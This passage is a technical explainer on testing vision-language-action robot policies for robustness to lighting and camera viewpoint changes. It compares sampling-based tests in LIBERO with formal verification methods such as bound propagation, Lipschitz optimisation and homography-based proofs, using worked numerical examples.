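# Testing Vision-Language-Action Models for Robustness to Lighting and Viewpoint: Formal Verification and Sampling

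## What it means for a robot policy to be robust to lighting and viewpoint

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images, an instruction and the robot's own state to robot actions. Developers build most VLAs by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text together, and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. A VLA is a policy, the robotics term for any rule that turns observations into actions. It gets most of its information about the scene from cameras, so its movements can change when something alters the images, such as a failed lamp, sun through a window or a tripod knocked a few centimetres sideways. A policy is robust to such changes if its behaviour stays acceptable when they happen. The difficulty is mostly in deciding which behaviour to measure and what counts as acceptable.

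### One query, from camera to motion

π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, makes a convenient example because its developers published the timing. At each query, according to Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, the network receives two or three colour images, a language command and a vector of joint angles. It returns an action chunk, the short sequence of future actions that a VLA outputs at one query. For π0 the chunk holds 50 actions, and the robot carries out only part of it. Arms that run at 20 actions per second execute 16 of them, which takes 0.8 seconds, before the next query; robots that run at 50 per second execute 25, which takes half a second. By then the gripper has moved, and perhaps an object has too, so the cameras record a new scene and the cycle starts again.

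*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) formally expresses the action chunk A as a function of the images x, the instruction ℓ and a window of recent robot states s, or A = f(x, ℓ, s) in shortened form.

Between two queries the robot moves open-loop, meaning that no new image affects it, so a shadow that crosses the table during that half-second changes nothing until the next query. Over a whole episode (one attempt at a task, from start to success or time limit), the system runs in closed loop, because each action changes what the camera records next. π0 generates a chunk by starting from random numbers and turning them into actions in ten steps, a technique called flow matching, so identical images can yield somewhat different chunks. To attribute a change in the actions to lighting, a tester has to hold that random start fixed or average over it.

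Robustness tests often use the same few openly available models. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter network that takes one 224-by-224-pixel image and an instruction, and runs at about six queries per second. *VLM4VLA* (2026) notes that the model uses no robot state. It outputs one action at a time instead of a chunk of actions. Each action is seven numbers, and the model assigns each number to one of 256 bins, so dimming the image slightly either leaves a number unchanged or moves it by at least one bin. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), outputs continuous values instead.

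SmolVLA is far smaller, at 450 million parameters. It takes images, an instruction and the robot's state, and outputs chunks of 50 actions. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) run it differently on real arms and in simulation. On real arms, the robot executes the full chunk before the next observation, while in simulation the model receives a new observation after every action. The model therefore gets fifty times as many camera observations per action in simulation, so simulated results come from a different closed loop from the one on the physical arm. The π0 family has grown since 2024 to include π0-FAST, π0.5 and π0.6. According to *π∗0.6* (2025), π0.6 derives from π0.5 and still outputs chunks, at 50 actions per second.

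### LIBERO

Most of the tests run in LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) originally built to study robots that learn one task after another. It contains 130 tasks built on the Robosuite simulator, with 50 human-teleoperated demonstrations for each. VLA researchers normally use 40 of them, in four groups of ten. In every Spatial task, the robot puts one of two identical bowls on a plate and must identify the right bowl by its location. The Object tasks vary the object to pick up, the Goal tasks keep the scene the same but vary the goal, and the Long tasks combine several steps. Shukor and colleagues, for instance, run ten trials per task and report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task.

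LIBERO defines completion through goal predicates such as On(A, B) or In(A, B), and the simulation ends once all of them are true. A success therefore records where the objects ended up, but not the path the arm took or anything it hit on the way.

The standard version also has very plain lighting. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, point out that the default configuration turns off shadows and reflections, which they had to turn on for their experiments. A high score on unmodified LIBERO is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to changes in lighting or camera placement. Researchers who want to test either have to add the variation themselves. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *LIBERO-Plus* by changing the pose and field of view of the external camera, and the intensity, direction, colour and shadow pattern of the light.

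### Perturbations and their ranges

A perturbation is a transformation T(x; θ) that alters an image x according to a list of numerical parameters θ. The parameters come from a continuous set Θ, called the perturbation range, which limits how much the image can change in the test.

Brightness and contrast changes have the simplest form, x' = a·x + b for every pixel, where a scales the contrast and b shifts the brightness. *CC-Cert* (2021) treats the two as separate perturbations, while *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines them with rotation, translation, scaling and shearing. If black is 0 and white is 1, a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The same a and b apply to the whole picture, so pixels cannot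 vary independently. OpenVLA's input consists of 150,528 numbers, but the images in this range form only a two-dimensional surface in that space. A test that let each pixel vary separately within its own limits would cover vastly more images than changing brightness and contrast can produce.

Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but pixel values change less simply with it. Each pixel in the rotated image corresponds to a position in the original. That position is rarely the centre of a pixel, so the new value is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. As the angle increases, a pixel near the edge of a dark mug may go from light to dark and back again.

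There is no such formula for camera position. A camera that moves to the left records a side of the mug that the original image does not contain, and may lose sight of part of the plate. T can then no longer work on x alone, so the tester needs the scene itself, real or simulated, and has to photograph or render it again from the new position. Strictly speaking, real lighting changes also require the scene, because a lamp casts shadows and makes highlights that depend on the shapes of the objects. Darkening the image with a·x + b only approximates the effect of dimming the lights in the room.

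Watanabe and colleagues use both sorts in one study. For testing, they describe a spotlight by six numbers (hue, saturation, value, intensity, height and cutoff angle), and the simulator renders it into the scene. For training, they adjust the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of finished images. A result about edited images applies to a lamp only to the extent that the editing reproduces the lamp's effect, which needs separate evidence.

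### Claims about a region and claims about points

Given T and Θ, a tester can make two kinds of claim:

- for every θ in Θ, the output is acceptable;
- at these n values of θ, the output was acceptable.

The first is a region claim and needs a proof. The second is a point claim, a record of what happened in n trials, and can be established by sampling, which means running the model at a finite number of chosen or random conditions and recording the results. Testing rotations from −10 to 10 degrees in one-degree steps covers 21 points and does not establish how the model behaves at 3.4 degrees. It may be reasonable to expect similar behavior at 3.4 degrees as at 3 and 4, but that is an assumption about the network. Batten and colleagues address the same problem in their proof method. They first fit limits on pixel values to a sample of transformations. Those limits may fail between the sampled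 values, so they then bound the largest possible violation over the whole range and correct for it.

Filling the gaps with more points soon becomes impractical, because twenty values for each of the six spotlight numbers make 64 million combinations. Random sampling avoids the grid and can estimate the share of Θ that leads to failure, which is often what a robot's owner wants to know, but a low estimate does not prove that there are no failures. A single θ with an unacceptable output is enough to refute the region claim.

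A region claim covers more values of θ than a point claim, but usually fewer situations. A proof over all brightness levels, for example, usually concerns one image, one instruction and one robot state. A π0 robot that queries its policy every half-second processes twenty sets of images in ten seconds, and once the lighting has changed the first action chunk, the later images show the arm in a different place. A sampled episode tests this whole sequence, but at only one value of θ.

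### Perception, action and task

Neither kind of claim specifies what "acceptable" means. Three definitions are common in the literature, and much confusion comes from treating evidence that a policy meets one as evidence that it meets another.

One definition of robustness is that the policy's perception output stays stable. Batten and colleagues call an image classifier robust if it gives every image in the range the same label as the original. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar definition to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It varies an attribute of the image on a scale from 0 to 1 and looks for intervals over which the prediction provably does not change. A VLA has no such output. In SmolVLA, the VLM passes internal features directly to the part that generates actions, and the network never outputs a label or a location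 for the mug. Testing a VLA's perception therefore requires choosing a proxy for it, such as those features or the underlying VLM's answer to a question about the scene.

A second answer concerns the action. The chunk that the model computes from the altered image should differ from the chunk it computes from the original by no more than a tolerance ε:

‖f(T(x; θ), ℓ, s) − f(x, ℓ, s)‖ ≤ ε

*RobustVLA* (2025) trains models towards a property of this kind, namely consistent actions under perturbations that preserve the meaning of the input. This is a sensible requirement when the lighting changes or an external camera moves, since neither change moves the mug or the robot, and the right motion in the robot's own coordinates stays the same. How the difference between actions is measured matters a lot, because an average over all the numbers in a chunk can stay small even when the one number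 that closes the gripper flips.

The third answer is that a policy is robust if it still completes the task, which in LIBERO means that the goal predicates become true. Watanabe and colleagues report both the success rate and a trajectory error, which is the distance between the gripper's positions with and without the spotlight.

A single picking task shows how much these can differ. Suppose a robot is told to put a mug on a plate, and the ceiling light dims during the task. The mug is 6 centimetres wide and the gripper opens to 8, which leaves one centimetre to spare on each side.

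A policy's action can fail even when the underlying VLM identifies the object correctly. Asked what is on the table, the VLM may still output "a mug" while the new action chunk moves the gripper 3 centimetres too far left and a finger lands on the rim. The label can't be used to detect this error because it contains no position. The VLM can also misidentify the mug as "a bowl" in the dim light while the action chunk hardly changes, because the motion depends on the object's position, not its name.

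The action may stay within tolerance while the task fails. If ε allows 5 millimetres of displacement per chunk, three consecutive chunks can each be displaced by 4 millimetres in the same direction, which puts the gripper 12 millimetres off, and the grasp misses. Fresh images might have let the policy correct the error or might have made it worse, and the tolerance alone does not determine which. The task may also succeed when the arm swings 10 centimetres from its usual path but still sets the mug on the plate. This violates the action property by a wide margin, but LIBERO still records a success, even if the arm knocked over a glass on the way.

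A policy that misses the mug by the same 3 centimetres in every light also has perfectly stable perception and actions. Stability is measured against the model's own unperturbed behaviour, so it is useful only where that behaviour is correct.

### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to establish a region claim mathematically, either by proving that a specification holds at every point in a perturbation range or by finding a counterexample. The specification is the exact statement to check. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives its usual form: if x lies in D_in, then f(x) lies in D_out. For a VLA, D_in would contain all images T(x; θ) with θ in Θ, and D_out would contain all acceptable action chunks.

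Perception and action properties fit this form, but task success does not when f is the VLA alone, because the network does not output the mug's final position. Expressing task success in this form would require adding a mathematical model of the arm, the objects and the camera.

A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always answers "true" or "false". Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. Some use bound propagation, which pushes upper and lower limits on the input through the network layer by layer. The resulting limits may be too loose to decide the question, in which case the verifier answers "unknown". Sampling, by contrast, is not sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe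 that a search which answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample will never reject a true specification but will accept false ones.

The field treats unsoundness as a much worse fault than failing to reach an answer. Under the rules of the annual competition for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

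Even a sound verifier normally proves its result about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network on the robot rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, and show that a result proved for the ideal network can be false for the deployed one. OpenVLA's developers measured its speed of six queries per second in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely than either.

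## How a proof covers a whole range of brightness or camera positions

A range of brightness levels contains infinitely many images, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's output instead of running the network on each image. It writes every pixel as a function of the perturbation's few parameters, finds the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over the range, and uses bound propagation to turn those pixel limits into output limits. If every output within the limits is acceptable, the specification holds over the whole range. Otherwise the verifier divides the range and repeats the calculation on each part. Every step can make the limits wider than the range of outputs the perturbed images produce, and a proof fails when the limits become too wide.

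### Two pixels and one brightness shift

Suppose a small network takes two pixels as input, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its decision depends on the margin m = x₂ − x₁ − 0.05 and stays the same as long as m is positive. In a real classifier, the margin is the chosen label's score minus a rival label's score. The same idea applies to the bins OpenVLA chooses for its actions.

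Now a change in light adds the same shift b, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, to both pixels. The decision stays the same for every such b, because the shift cancels out and (0.6 + b) − (0.4 + b) − 0.05 always equals 0.15.

A verifier that bounds each pixel separately can't prove that the margin stays positive. Its bounds are 0.3 to 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 to 0.7 for x₂. Within these bounds, the margin ranges from 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.05 to 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.35. This range includes negative numbers, so the verifier returns "unknown". The −0.05 comes from an image in which x₁ brightens by 0.1 while x₂ darkens by 0.1, and no uniform change in brightness produces that image.

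Splitting the range solves the problem here. If b lies between −0.1 and 0, then x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ is at least 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.05. If b lies between 0 and 0.1, then x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.6, so the margin is again at least 0.05. The two halves cover the whole range, which proves the specification. A piece of width w gives a lower limit of 0.15 − w on the margin, so any pieces narrower than 0.15 are narrow enough for the proof. The number of pieces multiplies with each added parameter, as it does for a grid of samples.

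### Brightness as an extra layer

The verifier can also avoid the problem by keeping track of the fact that both pixels depend on the same b. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, did this with a tool named Semantify-NN. They add the perturbation to the network as an extra first layer, which takes the parameters as input and outputs the pixels. For a contrast change c and a brightness shift b, each pixel x of the original image becomes

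x' = ReLU((1 + c)·x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + b − 1)

The ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Subtracting one ReLU from the other keeps x' between 0 and 1, so an overexposed pixel stays white. Because the new layer uses the same operations as the rest of the network, an existing verifier can process them together. For OpenVLA with a fixed instruction, adding the layer would cut the input from 150,528 numbers to two.

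The extra layer doesn't help a verifier that records only a lowest and a highest number for each neuron, because it would calculate the same two pixel ranges inside the new layer and arrive at −0.05 again. Mohapatra and colleagues used verifiers with linear limits, which give each neuron a lower and an upper limit of the form "slope times input plus constant". In the two-pixel example, such a verifier keeps the pixels as 0.4 + b and 0.6 + b. Subtracting the first from the second cancels b and leaves 0.2, and subtracting the constant 0.05 gives a margin of exactly 0.15.

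This made a large difference in their experiments, which used 200 test images for each network. One network had six layers and classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The perturbation changed the lightness of the image on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With separate limits for each pixel, the largest change the verifier could prove harmless averaged 0.001. The extra layer raised this to 0.047, and splitting the range raised it to 0.244. A grid search found changes that altered the label at 0.263 on average, so the proven limit is close to the largest change the network can actually withstand.

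### Bends in the network

Linear limits are exact for a network that only adds and subtracts, but a ReLU has a bend at zero. Suppose one neuron computes h = max(0, x₁ − 0.45), and the output y = 0.24 − 0.5x₁ + h has to stay positive while x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.5. The ReLU outputs zero up to x₁ = 0.45 and a positive number above it, so the verifier has to enclose the bent graph between straight lines. If it uses the simplest lower line, h ≥ 0, it finds that y could be as low as −0.01 at x₁ = 0.5. The true minimum is 0.015, at x₁ = 0.45.

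Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem at the bend, x₁ = 0.45. Below the bend h is exactly 0, and above it h is exactly x₁ − 0.45, so the verifier can show that y is at least 0.015 in both parts. A sloping lower line, h ≥ 0.5(x₁ − 0.45), would have given the same answer without a split, and some verifiers search for good slopes before splitting.

A verifier can split the perturbation range, as with b above, or split on whether a ReLU is on or off. The verifier VeeP, for example, splits the range and chooses the size of each piece as it runs. Splitting on ReLUs makes a verifier complete because it eventually reaches cases with no bends, but 30 undecided ReLUs can produce about a billion combinations. Most published proofs therefore cover small networks, and large models have features that add further difficulty, such as attention layers.

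### Rotation and interpolation

Each pixel's value changes linearly with brightness until it reaches black or white. Under rotation, the value follows a curve whose slope changes abruptly each time the pixel's source position in the original image crosses into a square formed by a different set of four pixels.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier with linear limits certifies a set of images in a single pass, it has also certified every weighted average of those images. Better lines can't change this. It is harmless for brightness, because the average of a darker and a lighter copy is another brightness level. But the average of two rotated copies shows both copies overlaid. Over a wide range of angles, some of these blends look like a different class, so the verifier has to split the range, even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly, because a single pass can't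 succeed.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that they would need about 40,000 pieces for good results on rotation. To reduce the computation, they calculate each neuron's limits separately for every piece, merge them, and construct the straight lines only once from the merged limits. On a two-layer network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average provable rotation rose from 0.6 degrees with no splitting to 46.2 degrees with half-degree intervals, each divided into 100 pieces whose limits were merged. A grid search found failures at 51.4 degrees. For a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the provable rotation rose from 0.008 to 10.7 degrees and the search found failures at 30.8, so the angles in between remain largely undecided.

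Batten and colleagues bound the pixel curves themselves. Constant limits enclose a curve very loosely, and one sloping line on each side is tighter. They use two line segments on each side, so the limits can follow a curve that rises and then falls. They tested this on a convolutional MNIST network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, using Venus, a complete verifier based on integer programming, with a 30-minute limit per image. Venus proved 20 per cent of 50 images robust with single lines and 48 per cent with two segments. The extra segments also reduce the number of calls to the verifier, which otherwise has to run once for every piece of the range. Their results on a six-layer network were much weaker. For rotations of up to 15 degrees, they proved 2 per cent of images robust, found counterexamples for 32 per cent and left the rest undecided.

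Because these segments fit only the sampled angles, Batten and colleagues use Lipschitz optimisation to bound how far the curve can cross them between those angles. A function is Lipschitz continuous if it never changes by more than some fixed number L, its Lipschitz constant, per unit of input. Given L, a verifier can use the function's values at a few points to bound its values everywhere between them.

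Suppose a lower line overshoots the pixel curve by 0.01 at 0 degrees and by 0.02 at 1 degree, and L is 0.06 per degree. The overshoot between the two points can't exceed their average plus half of L times the distance, which is 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search can stop once this limit is no more than 0.03, the largest overshoot found plus the tolerance. Because 0.045 is still too high, the search splits the interval at its midpoint and evaluates the overshoot there. If it is 0.02, the limit falls to 0.03 for the left half, which needs no more splitting, and to 0.035 for the right half. Splitting the right half, again with an overshoot of 0.02 at the new point, lowers its limit to 0.0275. Lowering the whole line by 0.03 then places it below the curve at every angle from 0 to 1 degree, including those not sampled.

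### Moving the camera

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend this method from flat image rotations to a camera that turns or moves in three dimensions. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface. It has a closed formula:

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R describes how the camera turned, t describes how it moved, and n and d give the surface's direction and distance. The 3-by-3 matrix H maps each pixel position in one view to a position in the other, using a division to account for depth.

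That division makes perspective harder than ordinary rotation. When the camera yaws (turns left or right) by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance p from the image centre takes its value from this distance in the original:

p₀ = f·(f·sin ψ + p·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − p·sin ψ)

With a focal length of 100 pixels and a 5-degree yaw, the central pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels away, while a pixel 50 pixels to its right takes its value from a point 11.4 pixels away. In one example, a pixel in a photograph of a stop sign goes from black to white to grey over 10 degrees of yaw.

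The Lipschitz step needs a limit on how fast p₀ can change, and no such limit exists if the denominator reaches zero. For the cameras that Durand and colleagues tested, the denominator reaches zero only at yaw angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside their test ranges. They show that within those ranges, the steepest change can occur only at the two ends or at one other angle that they can calculate, so the program gets its Lipschitz constant from a few evaluations. It fits and corrects the line segments for every pixel as before and passes them to Venus, which Durand's team modified to accept sloping limits.

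They compared their version with the earlier method on flat rotations, the only kind both can handle. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, calculating the pixel limits of one CIFAR-10 image took 99 seconds instead of 910, a reduction of 89 per cent. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the reduction was only 40 per cent. Much of the speed gain comes from processing pixels in parallel, which by itself cut the time by 53 to 85 per cent. The limits became only slightly tighter, enclosing about 1 per cent less area at 5 degrees and up to 7 per cent less at 20.

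They then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the verifier proved that a correct label stays correct.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
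| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |
| Timeouts, all movements | 0 | 2 | 178 |

These percentages are only lower limits on robustness, so they don't establish Durand and colleagues' conclusion that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera movement, though it may be true. The pixel limits also enclose images that no camera position would produce, so a failed proof doesn't show that the label changes. Only an actual camera position with a wrong label would show that. Timeouts also leave the question undecided, and there were 178 of them in what should be 600 queries for the traffic-sign network. A wider CIFAR-10 network had 5 proofs and 47 timeouts for pitch.

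The differences between movements are also hard to interpret. Durand and colleagues suggest that roll and sideways movement do best because they amount to a rotation and a shear of the image, which developers often include in training. But by their own formulas, vertical movement is just a stretch of the image, and only 24 per cent of the CIFAR-10 cases pass. The formulas also express camera movement only as a fraction of the camera's height above the surface. CIFAR-10 photographs don't come with that height, so a distance such as "one metre" depends on an assumed scene.

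Proofs are much harder to obtain for wider ranges. On MNIST, the share of images with a proof falls from 76 per cent at 1 degree of yaw to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range. The rotation results of Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that splitting could recover much of the loss, though it would take many more calls to the verifier.

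Their most realistic test uses a network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. OpenVLA's images have 49 times as many pixels. The network distinguishes the two cases well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). But the verifier certified only 16 per cent of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

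A 10-centimetre movement probably would not change the label in the other 84 per cent. For a camera 30 metres above the ground, the homography for a sideways movement of that size shifts each pixel in such a small image by at most about 0.05 of a pixel. Loose limits may explain part of the result. In the competition tests, the Lipschitz tolerance alone could make each pixel's limits 0.01 too wide on either side, however small the movement. These errors are independent from pixel to pixel, like the separate limits in the two-pixel example.

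### What the proof assumes about the image

All these proofs are about images that a formula generates, so they apply to a real camera only if the formula describes what that camera would record.

When a camera moves, the homography is exact only for points on the chosen surface, such as a tabletop, and not for a mug standing on it. Suppose a camera looks straight down from 1 metre above a table and shifts sideways by 10 centimetres. With a focal length of 200 pixels, the table moves by 20 pixels in the image, while the rim of a 10-centimetre mug moves by 22. The formula puts the rim 2 pixels from where it should be and leaves out the side of the mug that comes into view. A proof about the formula's images therefore does not guarantee anything about the image the robot receives. The formula for pure rotation about the centre of the lens is valid for scenes of any shape, but someone who knocks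 a tripod usually moves the camera as well as turning it.

Even a pure rotation brings new parts of the scene into view at the edge, and the original image has no data for them. Durand and colleagues fill the gap with black, as most benchmarks do. The result depends partly on how these missing pixels are filled in. When they repeated the border pixels instead, the share of CIFAR-10 images with a proof for 2.5 degrees of yaw rose from 34 to 42 per cent.

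The formula also has to be correct. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues issued an erratum to their equation for roll, which had left out the offsets for the image centre, so a roll of zero degrees would have moved the image. The conference supplement to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* still contains the uncorrected equation, although the matrix printed just above it is correct. The equation for sideways movement has an error that the erratum doesn't cover. It gives the source position as u + Δy(y_c/f − v/z), whereas the matrix beside it gives u + Δy(y_c − v)/z. Only the matrix version has consistent units.

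Errors in the text don't necessarily affect the program, but later in the month they also recorded corrections to the code. One added a missing term, the slope of the fitted line, to the Lipschitz constant. If that constant is too small, the correction to the line may be too small, which can make a "proof" unsound. They don't state in the erratum whether they reran the experiments, and the percentages in the corrected version match those in the conference supplement.

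Several groups have tried to cover scenes that aren't flat by modeling the camera more fully. One approach trains a generative network to turn a camera position into an image, then verifies the generator and the controller as one network. The proof covers only the images the generator produces, which may differ from the camera's. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) instead derives its generator's parameters from coordinate geometry, but it requires a known flat target. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the camera's geometry can also be written as a neural network, so that an ordinary robustness query on the combined network covers the control actions for a small region of camera positions. However, according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), propagating bounds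 through steps that turn one image into another often gives limits too loose to be useful.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the renderer itself. Its scenes consist of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs of a real place. To draw a pixel, the renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, calculates how opaque it is at that pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Linear limits work well for most of these steps, but not for sorting the blobs by depth. If several blobs could be in front for some camera position in the range, adding up the worst case for each can turn the pixel white. The method therefore compares every pair of blobs instead of sorting them. It produces a darkest and a brightest possible image, and every view in the range lies between them. It handles up to 750,000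 blobs and both kinds of camera movement. A follow-up with the same title (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) passes these limits on to the neural networks that process the images.

This removes the need for a flat scene, but the proof now depends on how accurately the blobs reproduce the real place. It still doesn't solve the lighting problem, because each blob in Li and colleagues' scenes has a fixed colour and the model has no light source to move.

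Lamps are easy to handle as long as only their intensity changes. Light from different sources adds up, so the image is the sum of the room's image without the lamp and the lamp's contribution, including shadows, multiplied by its intensity. Each pixel's value therefore changes linearly with the lamp's intensity, at least before the camera applies exposure and colour processing. Given one image of each contribution, a verifier could treat this much like a brightness shift.

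When the lamp moves, its shadows move too, and where they fall depends on the shape of every object in the scene. A pixel at the edge of a sharp shadow may jump from 0.7 to 0.2 when the lamp shifts by a millimetre. A function with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method of Durand and colleagues does not apply. Softer shadows have a finite constant, but it is large. The verifier could instead let every pixel that the shadow might reach take any value from 0.2 to 0.7, but it would then have to account for patterns of light and dark that no shadow could form. Watanabe and colleagues, whose spotlight has a variable height and cone angle, render one setting at a time and use an optimiser to search for harmful ones.

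## What has been proved about vision-language models and robot models

A search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no deterministic proof that a complete VLA behaves acceptably over a range of lighting or camera positions. The search may have missed a paper, but *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) also describes existing verifiers as workable only on networks far smaller than a modern robot policy. The published proofs cover parts of the problem, such as the final matching step of a VLM, a small module attached to a VLA, or a video classifier with about ten layers.

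### Why the limits loosen inside a VLA

A verifier that used the extra brightness layer of Mohapatra and colleagues would still have to propagate bounds through all of OpenVLA, and the slack from each layer carries over to the next. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a crude bound that shows how fast the slack can grow. If each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 1.5, this bound is about 58 after ten layers and about 430,000 after 32, the number of transformer layers in OpenVLA's language model. The real network stretches differences far less, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Linear bounds account for some of this, but they also accumulate slack.

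Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different image patches and words, causes a separate problem. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies a "query" from one patch by a "key" from another, and both depend on the image. Suppose a change in light turns the query into 1 + t and the key into 1 − t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Limiting each factor separately to between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a product between 0.81 and 1.21, a range 40 times too wide. Linear limits account for both factors' dependence on t, but they have to enclose the curve t² between straight lines.

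The network then uses a softmax to turn the products into positive weights that add up to 1. If there are two patches and their products differ by at most 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both patches carry the value 10, their weighted average is always 10. But a verifier that bounds the two weights separately doesn't use the fact that they add up to 1, so it calculates an average between 5.4 and 14.6.

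Layer normalisation divides a list of numbers by its own standard deviation. When the lower bound on that deviation is close to zero, the upper bound on the result is very large. Some researchers have removed the operation. The vision transformers in the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe use batch normalisation instead, which divides by a number that is fixed after training.

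The way a VLA produces actions adds to the work of verification. To prove that OpenVLA's first action number stays in the same bin, a verifier must show that the winning bin outscores the 255 others over the whole range. OpenVLA then uses that bin as input when it generates the next number. If the limits leave three possible bins for each of the seven numbers, the verifier must consider 2,187 possible actions.

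Flow matching has no bins, but it runs the same network repeatedly. Each step changes the current numbers x into x + dt·v(x), where v is the network's output and dt is the step size. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that x occurs twice in this formula, and that treating the two occurrences as independent widens the computed limits. With v(x) = −x and ten steps of 0.1, a starting range of −1 to 1 shrinks to about −0.35 to 0.35, but a verifier that ignores the connection computes a range of −2.6 to 2.6. Huang and colleagues keep the connection by describing both terms with the same coefficients. A proof for π0 would also have to fix the random start or include it in the range.

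### The size of the networks in recent work

The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They are shallow and narrow by design, because full-sized transformers were too hard to verify. OpenVLA is roughly 100,000 times larger and SmolVLA about 6,000 times. The specification allows every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

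| Network | Parameters | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | no proof found |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | no proof found |

The first four rows come from Ladner and colleagues' list of benchmarks. Somebody proposed each network on that list as a test, and a verifier may have solved all, some or none of the questions about it.

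Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The image generator draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead of a car, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the given distance. It can split the input range finely because there are only five inputs (the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings). The taxiing controller is the closest of these to a robot policy, since it turns generated pictures of a taxiway into steering. Its specification limits the controller's output over a range of aircraft positions. A lighting range for a VLA would have few parameters too, so the main obstacle is the network that turns the image into an action.

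### Certificates along a text direction

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026), Peiyu Yang and colleagues avoid most of that network by starting their proof after the image encoder, so they don't have to bound a transformer. They work with CLIP, which converts images and captions such as "a photo of a mug" into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 and gives an image the label whose caption embedding has the largest inner product with the image embedding.

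They describe a change with two captions that differ in one attribute, for example "a photo of a mug" and "a dim photo of a mug". The two caption embeddings define a plane. The image embedding z splits into a part in that plane, with length r, and a part z⊥ perpendicular to it. Let e₁ be the first caption's embedding and e₂ the direction in the plane at right angles to it, on the side of the second caption. Turning the first part through an angle φ and leaving z⊥ alone gives

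γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

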